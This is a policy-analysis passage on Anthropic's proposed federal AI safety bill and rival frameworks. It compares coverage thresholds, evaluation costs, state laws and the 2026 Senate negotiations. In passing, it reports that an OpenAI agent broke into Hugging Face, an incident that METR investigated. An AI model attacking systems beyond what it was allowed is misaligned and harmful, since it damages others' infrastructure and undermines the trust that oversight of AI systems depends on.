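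Some of Anthropic's other June proposals were also tougher than the bill in Congress. Anthropic proposed fines that scale with worldwide revenue, while the FRONTIER Act caps most fines at $1 million per violation per day. Under that cap, a violation lasting a full year would cost a company with $65 billion in annual revenue at most about 0.6% of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act also has no whistleblower protections. Anthropic's framework proposed them, and the June discussion draft included them, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*.

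The FRONTIER Act sets much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than Anthropic's June framework, which would have allowed 15 days. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The promised revision

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported on 20 October that the leak had put Anthropic on the defensive. By then, Cimino had said that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would change it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promise that day.

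Cimino made one fairly specific commitment. Anthropic would make clearer that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. This would partly answer Bullock, because a state could require qualifications that the federal law did not. But requirements might then vary by state, and most states might set none. A federal licence would address the problem more directly. Cimino offered to discuss blocking and the harm threshold further but did not promise a particular change.

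No revised text had become public by early December. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei published what he called an early outline for legislation, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier AI. The essay came as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

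The outline is more ambitious than the October draft in at least one respect, because it includes the pacing ideas that Cimino said Anthropic did not yet know how to put into a bill. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, which could make it harder for a developer to hide a problem. Anthropic has already started working with such evaluators voluntarily. But the outline has no clauses on evaluator licences, judges or state courts to compare with the leaked draft, so it does not show whether Anthropic has changed its position on the points its critics disliked most.

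## Which developers the proposed rules would bind, and at what cost

Critics say Anthropic wants rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Whether its proposals would do that depends largely on which companies they cover. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois exempt small companies from the most expensive duties, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own framework would do the same. But Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of the others', so its rules could bind a mid-sized developer that none of the others would cover.

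### The coverage thresholds

The first test in each of these texts is the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in operations. A second, financial test limits the main duties to large developers. California's SB 53 set the pattern in 2025, aiming to cover the largest developers without burdening smaller ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's legislature later replaced the RAISE Act's original test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

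| | Training computing, in operations | Money test for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | The same, counting affiliates |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
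| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | Not reported; probably the same as the framework |

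Press reports on the draft bill mention a computing threshold but not a financial one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, so the bill probably includes the framework's financial threshold too.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about $14 million, and one with 10<sup>26</sup> about $140 million. Many startups can raise $14 million, so if the draft had only a computing threshold, David Sacks could well be right that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". But the framework also has a money test, which would make him wrong for the foreseeable future because few companies earn $500 million a year from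 AI or spend $1 billion a year developing it.

### The companies covered today

Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so any list of covered companies is partly guesswork. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says SB 53 affects "only a handful" of companies.

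All the texts in the table almost certainly cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and very probably cover Meta too. All five are also likely to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue tests and train their own models. The state laws cover them only if at least one of those models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, but they would more easily reach Anthropic's lower threshold.

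That threshold would also add to Anthropic's own duties. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has one model above their computing threshold, but it must report only on models above that threshold. A covered company could therefore release a very capable model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without publishing a report on it. Under Anthropic's framework, the company would have to test that model and disclose the results.

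Some companies pass the computing test but not the money test, and the texts treat them differently:

- New York requires a short public report on each new model and notice of serious safety incidents, according to the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. Its main fines apply only to large developers, and universities doing academic research are exempt.
- The FRONTIER Act has similar reporting duties, but any frontier developer that breaks them, however small, could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.
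- Anthropic's framework places no duties on these companies at all.

For the smallest developers, then, Anthropic's proposal is the most lenient of the three.

### A startup that builds on another company's model

Most AI startups pay to use a large model that runs on its developer's servers, or download an open-weight model and adapt it, rather than train their own. None of the proposed rules would regulate a startup that only pays for access to Claude or ChatGPT, because it has not trained a model.

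It is harder to tell whether the rules would bind a startup that adapts a downloaded model. Under the FRONTIER Act and the RAISE Act, a model's total computing includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If the original developer used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the startup adds 10<sup>22</sup>, the adapted model is above the threshold, although the startup did only 0.005% of the computing.

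New York's definition of a frontier developer largely solves this problem, because it refers to the computing that "the person has used". The US House of Representatives bill is less clear, because it covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model with enough computing, which could arguably include the startup. Even then, the startup would have to file only the lighter reports, since it would not have spent $1 billion on AI development. A sentence limiting the count to a company's own computing would remove the ambiguity. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem for small companies, because its money test would exempt the startup however the operations were counted.

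### A mid-sized lab that trains its own models

The thresholds matter most to a lab that is growing. The hypothetical lab below sells only AI products, and each row is one year.

| Revenue | Spending on AI development | Largest model | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $600 million | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
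| $600 million | $700 million | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Not covered | Not covered | Fully covered |
| $800 million | $900 million | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Fully covered | Covered as "large" | Fully covered |

In the second year, only Anthropic's framework applies. The lab would need an independent evaluator, a risk report every six months and a security programme that can resist theft by insiders. Current law requires none of these from competitors in the same position. This is the best support in the legal texts for the charge against Anthropic.

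From the third year, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether a lab follows its own safety plan. Only "very large" developers would also face more demanding assessments by a licensed evaluator, at least every six months. Anthropic's proposal has no such tiers, so a lab with $501 million in revenue would have the same duties as a company earning 100 times as much, although its fines, which scale with revenue, would be smaller.

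Anthropic's framework would also cover well-funded labs with little revenue. A lab that spends $2 billion a year, earns $10 million and trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would earn too little to count as large under either the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, but it would meet Anthropic's spending test. Covering such a lab makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. But well-funded newcomers are also among the most likely to become serious competitors to Anthropic.

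### A developer of open-weight models

Revenue tests tend to favour developers that give their models away, because they may earn little even from a powerful model. An open-weight startup with less than $500 million in revenue would escape the main duties of all three state laws. Anthropic's spending test could still cover such a startup, but only if the company spent more than $1 billion a year.

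None of the texts bans open weights. A large company such as Meta could publish a model's weights after completing the required tests and reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model is one example of a significant change that can require a new risk assessment and public report.

The rules on blocking models would be harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a significant risk of catastrophe remained despite the developer's safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so an evaluator would probably find more remaining risk in an open model than in an equally capable closed one. An order to restrict an open model already in use would also achieve little once people had copied it.

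This difference reflects a real gap in risk, so it is not evidence of bad faith. But it means a neutral rule could stop an open release and allow a closed one, depriving startups of a model they would have used. Chinese open-weight developers may also be able to ignore American rules if they have no staff or assets in the United States. An American startup could then switch from an American open model to a Chinese one, which would hurt the American developer without making anyone safer.

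### What outside evaluation might cost

Both sides argue about compliance costs, but few figures are public. One comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the investigation used the equivalent of about $400,000 worth of AI, because people needed AI models to analyse what the agent had done. The figure excludes staff time and covers one incident rather than a full evaluation of a developer's models, so it is better treated as a sign of how expensive the computing can be than as the price of an evaluation.

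The table below uses that figure and two invented prices to estimate the cost of three evaluations a year. It compares a company at the $500 million revenue threshold with Anthropic at its August revenue rate of $65 billion a year.

| Price of one evaluation | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $1.2 million | 0.24% | 0.002% |
| $2 million | $6 million | 1.2% | 0.009% |
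| $5 million | $15 million | 3% | 0.02% |

Whatever an evaluation costs, the smaller company would pay 130 times as large a share of its revenue as the larger one. At $5 million per evaluation, the smaller company would notice the cost, but it probably wouldn't be driven out of the market. On the earlier assumptions, training a model at the state laws' threshold would cost it about $140 million in computing, and a year of evaluations would cost about 11% of that. Training a model at Anthropic's threshold costs only about $14 million, and a year of evaluations could cost more.

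Startups would also pay indirectly if developers raised their prices to cover the cost. If Anthropic passed on the full $15 million, a startup that spends $100,000 a year on Claude would pay about $23 more.

Developers may face other charges. New York divides its office's running costs among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify their basis. Equal shares would burden the smallest company most, while shares based on revenue would largely avoid this. The FRONTIER Act also charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them.

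#### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an auditor must check once a year whether a large developer has met its obligations under the law, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the endorsements as a sign that leading developers did not expect the law to be burdensome.

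Several technology trade groups argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this a weak argument. The argument has some merit, since inexperienced auditors could be slow, expensive or too easily satisfied. But the groups had almost 18 months to help write standards between the governor's signature and the first audits, and auditors have little reason to enter the market before the law requires audits.

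### The Massachusetts evaluation bill

Anthropic went further than other large developers in Massachusetts. In July the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require large frontier developers to hire outside evaluators at least once every 120 days. These evaluators would independently assess how dangerous a developer's models were, while an annual audit would check whether the developer had followed the rules. The evaluators would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

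Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported. The number of outside reviews each text requires may help to explain why:

| | Outside reviews a year |
|---|---|
| California and New York | None |
| Illinois | 1 audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | 1 audit |
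| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | 1 audit and at least 2 assessments |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | 1 audit and at least 3 evaluations |

Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. That could happen if the same staff have to prepare a release and answer an evaluator's questions. But *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate amendment that added the evaluations, puts them on a fixed schedule and does not make a developer wait for the results before releasing a model.

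CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, opposed an earlier Massachusetts House proposal for AI audits. They said the burden would be heaviest for small businesses and startups, and that the state should first study whether there were enough qualified evaluators, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. The concern about startups does not apply to the Senate's amendment, which requires audits and evaluations only of large frontier developers. The shortage of evaluators is a stronger objection in Massachusetts than in Illinois, because the Massachusetts duties could begin as early as 1 January 2027.

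The amendment lets developers pay evaluators at market rates if no public or pooled fund exists, and lets them split the work among several specialists. Splitting the work would make it easier to find qualified people, but it might raise the total cost because each specialist would have to learn how the company's systems work.

#### Wording shared with Anthropic's framework

Parts of the amendment closely follow the framework that Anthropic published six weeks earlier. Anthropic recommended "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators", and the amendment directs the state's attorney general to work on "exploring a licensing system to qualify third party evaluators". Under both texts, the evaluator would also comment on the same four aspects of a developer's risk report: whether it contains enough information, how rigorous it is, whether the redactions are justified, and whether the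 evaluator disagrees with its claims.

The amendment's similarity to the framework suggests that Anthropic would find the rules easier to follow than OpenAI or Google would. It does not prove that Anthropic wrote the amendment, because legislators could have copied the public framework on their own. The amendment is also stricter, setting a 120-day interval for evaluations where the framework asked only for "regular" ones.

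The Massachusetts bill had not become law by early December. The House version has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have until 5 January to agree on a final text (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Advantages that thresholds do not prevent

Exempting small companies from a safety law does not protect them from every policy that Anthropic supports.

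#### Cheaper training

Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed computing threshold meant for a few exceptional systems would then cover a large part of the industry. These figures are for models rather than companies, however, and the money tests would still exempt many of the models' developers.

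Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let dangerous models fall below the threshold. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in the third year. It would fall below the state threshold after one year but below Anthropic's only after three, which is the best safety argument for Anthropic's lower figure.

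The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, confirms that the act allows officials to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. That protects smaller companies from gradually being drawn in, but only Congress could respond if a dangerous model became cheap to train. Anthropic suggested that a test of a model's abilities might eventually be needed. Such a test would measure danger better than computing power does, and it could cover a small lab that made a breakthrough in efficiency if Congress also dropped the financial test.

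#### Limits on distillation and chip exports

Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, is one of the cheapest ways to build a model close to the frontier. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026. A small company can therefore distil a powerful model and stay below the computing threshold.

Anthropic separately wants to restrict distillation. Its framework would set up channels for large developers to report "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Amodei's September essay proposed a crackdown. Anthropic has a fair claim that competitors should not copy its work without permission. But a ban on unauthorised distillation would protect its lead over companies of every size, including startups below the thresholds. The ban would do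 the most harm if it also stopped startups from using open models that someone else had distilled.

Export controls on AI chips are aimed mainly at China. They would help Anthropic compete with Chinese developers, but they could deprive American startups of good free models such as China's Kimi K2.5. They might also leave more chips for American buyers, so their overall effect on small American companies is uncertain.

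#### Standards based on existing practice

Complying with a law costs a developer less when it already does what the law requires. New York's legislature noted in the RAISE Act that major developers already published safety frameworks as standard practice. A company that grows past the revenue threshold would have to create a framework from scratch, while established companies would mostly need to adjust their existing documents.

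This advantage is probably small for published documents, because a newcomer can copy their structure. It may be larger for security and outside evaluation, which need specialised staff. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage by giving newly covered companies more time. Illinois gives them 90 days before the audit duty begins, and the Massachusetts amendment gives them 180.

### Weighing the evidence on smaller rivals

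It would strongly support the charge if Anthropic had opposed exemptions for small companies, or had asked for duties on developers whose models posed little danger. Internal documents showing that it chose a threshold with particular competitors in mind would be even stronger evidence. Evidence against the charge would include Anthropic widening the exemptions over time, or supporting rules that cost it money and did not affect small companies.

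The evidence favours Anthropic on the charge that it was trying to hold back startups. Its 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, considered covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million and invited startups to comment. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised the figure to $500 million, which exempted more companies. It also supported the Massachusetts evaluations, which would bind Anthropic itself and which two of its largest competitors opposed. A company trying to hold back startups would gain little from either choice. Supporting the evaluations could still have given Anthropic an edge over OpenAI and Google, which is a separate concern, if it was better prepared for them.

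The evidence about mid-sized labs is more mixed. Anthropic's proposal would place heavier duties on a growing competitor than the FRONTIER Act would, because it has a lower computing threshold, a spending test and no tiers. Each of these features has a plausible safety purpose, and critics have based the charge on hypothetical labs. They could strengthen it by identifying a real developer in that position and asking what an evaluation would cost it. If Anthropic accepted the FRONTIER Act's tiers, the charge would carry less weight, and Anthropic and its largest competitors would still face the strictest checks.

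The critics' case is strongest on open models and distillation, where the exemptions help startups least. How much harm Anthropic's proposals would do there depends on details the company has not settled, especially how an evaluator should judge a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

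## Whether the spending has changed what Congress does

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by early December 2026, so Anthropic's spending had not led to one. The company may still have had influence, because lobbying can change a bill's timing or contents even if it never becomes law. The best evidence comes from the Senate, where Anthropic's objections reportedly delayed a bipartisan bill in October.

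### Congress before the donations

Opposition in Congress to overriding state AI laws was strong before Anthropic gave anything to Public First Action. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a deal with Ted Cruz to limit state AI rules. She then introduced an amendment to remove the limits, and it passed with 99 votes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Later that year, the White House tried to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the idea controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in" (Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*). Blackburn already agreed with Public First Action when it began advertising for her in February 2026.

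Interest in a federal law had other sources too. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported renewed momentum for a federal law, no clear plan for passing one, and disagreement among Republicans about AI's effects on voters and children. Anthropic had made its first donation by then, but the White House's proposal is a simpler explanation for the renewed momentum.

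Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the main Senate bill of 2026, which was also partly a revival. Thune and Klobuchar had got similar legislation through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### The Senate talks in September

The Senate had little time for an AI bill in the second half of 2026. On 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). The day before, President Donald Trump reportedly met Cruz, Blackburn and other Republican senators about a larger AI package that included a children's online safety bill. Any AI safety bill would have had to compete for time with that package and the election campaign.

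On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead", although the bill was still the most likely route to any action that year.

By then the negotiators were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary could have asked AI developers to prove that they were meeting it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

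In a hypothetical case, the commerce secretary learns that a model can help people attack hospital software and asks the developer what precautions it took. The developer sends its test results and describes the safeguards it added. If it had known about the weakness and done nothing, it would probably have broken its duty, even if no law had named that particular test.

This flexibility is the main advantage of a duty of care, because Congress would not have to amend the law whenever a new danger appeared. But companies cannot be sure in advance which precautions will satisfy the government, and a large developer can hire lawyers to reduce that uncertainty more easily than a small one. Anthropic's framework mostly lists specific duties, such as publishing risk reports and hiring an evaluator, which are easier to plan for but can become outdated.

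#### Why the senators did not agree

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the September negotiations but had given feedback earlier. She opposed a light-touch approach and overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and called for strong national standards and independent testing.

Republican leaders were doubtful for other reasons. John Barrasso, the majority whip, told reporters that he did not see a solution that would get a vote, and mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities. Thune was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction". Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Dario Amodei and the heads of rival companies called for a slowdown.

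Trump made an agreement even harder to reach by calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, disagreed with the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to set the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law.

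By 16 September, the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. He said he was frustrated by the delay. The next day he blocked a Democratic AI bill.

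Cruz blamed the standstill on the lack of agreement between the parties, and the objections of Cantwell and the Republican leaders are enough to explain it without Anthropic. The company last edited its leaked draft bill on 29 September, the day the standstill became public. That version came too late to shape the September talks, though earlier versions might have.

### The bill that stalled in October

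The talks apparently recovered within a few weeks. In late October, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were reportedly close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, reported this, citing unnamed sources, and the financial news service Newsquawk summarised its report.

According to the summary, Anthropic disagreed on two points. It wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks of its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The summary does not explain "ongoing", but the power would presumably have let Commerce keep restricting a model over time.

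Anthropic was therefore asking for the bill to be stricter on disclosure and weaker on enforcement. Both requests fit its other positions. It had supported several state transparency laws, and its own draft bill, leaked earlier that month, allowed a court to halt a model for only 45 days. Its objection to the injunction power also supports the view of some safety advocates that Anthropic was too worried about government abuse. The objection fits less well with the charge that the company wants the toughest possible rules to keep rivals out.

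The proposal senators discussed in September already included a power to block models. The negotiators may have changed it by late October, but without seeing each draft, nobody outside the talks can tell whether Anthropic got the wording changed.

Senators can introduce a bill over a company's objections. If Anthropic's objections did stop this one, the most likely reason is that a safety bill opposed by the developer best known for wanting regulation would have struggled to win support, particularly from Democrats. The unnamed sources may also have had reasons to blame Anthropic for a delay that had several causes.

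The report appeared shortly before the midterms, and Cruz had already said that any committee vote would have to wait until after them. Anthropic may have delayed the bill's introduction, but it probably did not deprive the bill of a realistic chance of becoming law in 2026.

### The other federal bills

Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of bills on AI by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three bipartisan bills dealt directly with dangerous models:

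| Sponsors | Main proposal | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | The FRONTIER Act, with federal oversight of frontier developers | Introduced, but without enough support to advance |
| Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Testing of advanced models by the Energy Department | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and a Homeland Security power to order shutdowns | Lieu urging colleagues to support it |

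Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the alarm over AI in September gave Hawley and Blumenthal a chance to press congressional leaders for a vote. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and wanted a firmer process.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Part of the opposition may have come from confusing the bill with the June discussion draft. Roll Call described the bill as overriding state laws on AI development for three years, but only the draft did that. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

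None of these bills had become law by early December, and at the end of November Stanton described AI legislation as largely stalled. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, though they could reuse the text and the agreements behind it.

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access to a company's safety practices. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast its abilities advance across the industry.

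The testing proposal is stronger than Anthropic's October draft, which let evaluators certify themselves. The new principle would have the government license them. The draft allowed the government to ask a court to stop a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now suggested letting the government block releases, internal use and training that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process.

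These changes address two of the main objections that safety advocates had raised six weeks earlier. Their effect still depends largely on the details, because a court might have to approve each order under the "administrative process", and a later bill could define "unacceptable" narrowly.

The limit on self-improvement is newer. Amodei is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human involvement. He suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Under a 90-day wait, a developer that finished training such a model on 1 March could not use it for this research until 30 May.

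Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it has already adopted a 14-day wait. It wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. Amodei explains the difference by saying that no one should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Anthropic would also lose ground to its rivals if it alone waited that long, which a law binding all of them would largely prevent.

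#### The response in Washington

David Sacks, now a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. The waiting period would be a poor example of this if it applied only to models well ahead of everything else available, because it would slow the leading company and give the others time to catch up. But if "significantly greater" meant more capable than a company's own previous model, a developer trying to catch up would also have to wait.

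VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. Their position was notable because OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future. Because all three companies asked for limits, it is harder to treat the proposals as Anthropic's plan against its largest competitors, though they could still be a plan that suits all three.

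Support from AI executives may not help a bill much. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that they were becoming a political liability. A senator might agree with one of Amodei's principles but prefer that someone else argue for it.

The White House has accepted some voluntary measures. Amodei wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But the accord is not a statute, so a company could presumably stop following it without breaking the law.

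### Prospects for a law in 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Associated Press that AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that she expected Democrats to be much more active on AI regulation and that some Republicans might join them after seeing the consequences of inaction.

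Control of Congress is not enough to pass a law that Trump opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the administration to veto any AI regulation and thought a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely.

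A bill that Trump could accept would probably be weaker than the one Democrats want. It might also override more state laws, since he has tried to do that by executive order. Anthropic could then face the harder choice of whether a weak bill is better than none. In 2026, it could support strong federal rules in principle without making that choice.

### What drew Congress's attention

Anthropic gave the second $20 million to draw more attention to the AI debate, and the debate did get more attention. But the timing suggests that most of the increase had other causes.

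Public First Action had received the first donation by February, but attention rose mainly in two later jumps. The first followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the second came in September, when lawmakers were reacting to what Roll Call called "dire warnings from industry" about national security. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) similarly described increasingly urgent warnings meeting resistance in Washington. A steady supply of advocacy money could have added to the effect of these events, but it does not explain the timing of the two jumps.

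The summer's incidents, including the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, made warnings about AI somewhat more credible. The coalition that wrote to the Senate's leaders in September cited the incidents when it asked for binding rules. Warnings from Anthropic's staff also reached lawmakers who rejected the company's approach. In October Senator Bernie Moreno used an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction to attack the company.

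Public opinion was also worrying politicians. In the poll that Anthropic cited in February, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. The poll came before both donations, so they could not have influenced the result. Parthasarathy thought that midterm voters had signalled that they were unhappy about AI. This helps to explain why Democrats made AI a priority after the election, though many voters may have been angrier about data centres than about dangerous models.

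Anthropic contributed to the jumps in attention, but mostly through its announcements. It unveiled Mythos Preview, and Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Publishing an essay costs almost nothing compared with $40 million. But the Senate talks gained momentum two days before that essay appeared and ran into trouble the day before it, so the essay caused neither.

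A researcher could test the effect of the advertising by comparing what lawmakers did before and after Public First Action advertised in their districts. Choosing a fair comparison would be difficult because the group's $15 million project supported Republicans who had already backed AI safeguards. These lawmakers would probably have voted for regulation more often than their colleagues even without the advertisements.

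### Research on lobbying and advocacy

Research by political scientists and economists on related questions in other industries suggests that spending can buy attention and slightly change a bill's odds of passing, but rarely decides the outcome.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues through Congress and federal agencies and interviewed people lobbying on each side. On roughly 60% of the issues, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because well-funded and poorly funded groups often worked together and partly because existing policy is hard to change.

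This suggests that Anthropic had an easier task on preemption than on safety rules. Its side could keep state AI laws just by stopping Congress from acting, but to get binding evaluations it had to persuade both chambers and probably the president. By early December, Congress had neither preempted state AI laws nor made evaluations binding.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated how lobbying spending affected the chances that federal energy policies would become law in the 2007–2008 Congress. The effect was statistically significant but very small. Lobbying still earned an estimated average return of over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

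The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic. Suppose the company's spending raised a strong safety law's chance of passing from 5% to 7%. The chance of it failing would drop only from 95% to 93%, so the lack of a law in 2026 is almost no evidence about whether the spending had an effect that small. Anthropic's two donations and its lobbying in the first half of the year cost about $43.5 million. Spending that much to gain two percentage points would be worthwhile if the company valued the law at more than about $2.2 billion, whether for its own business or for the public.

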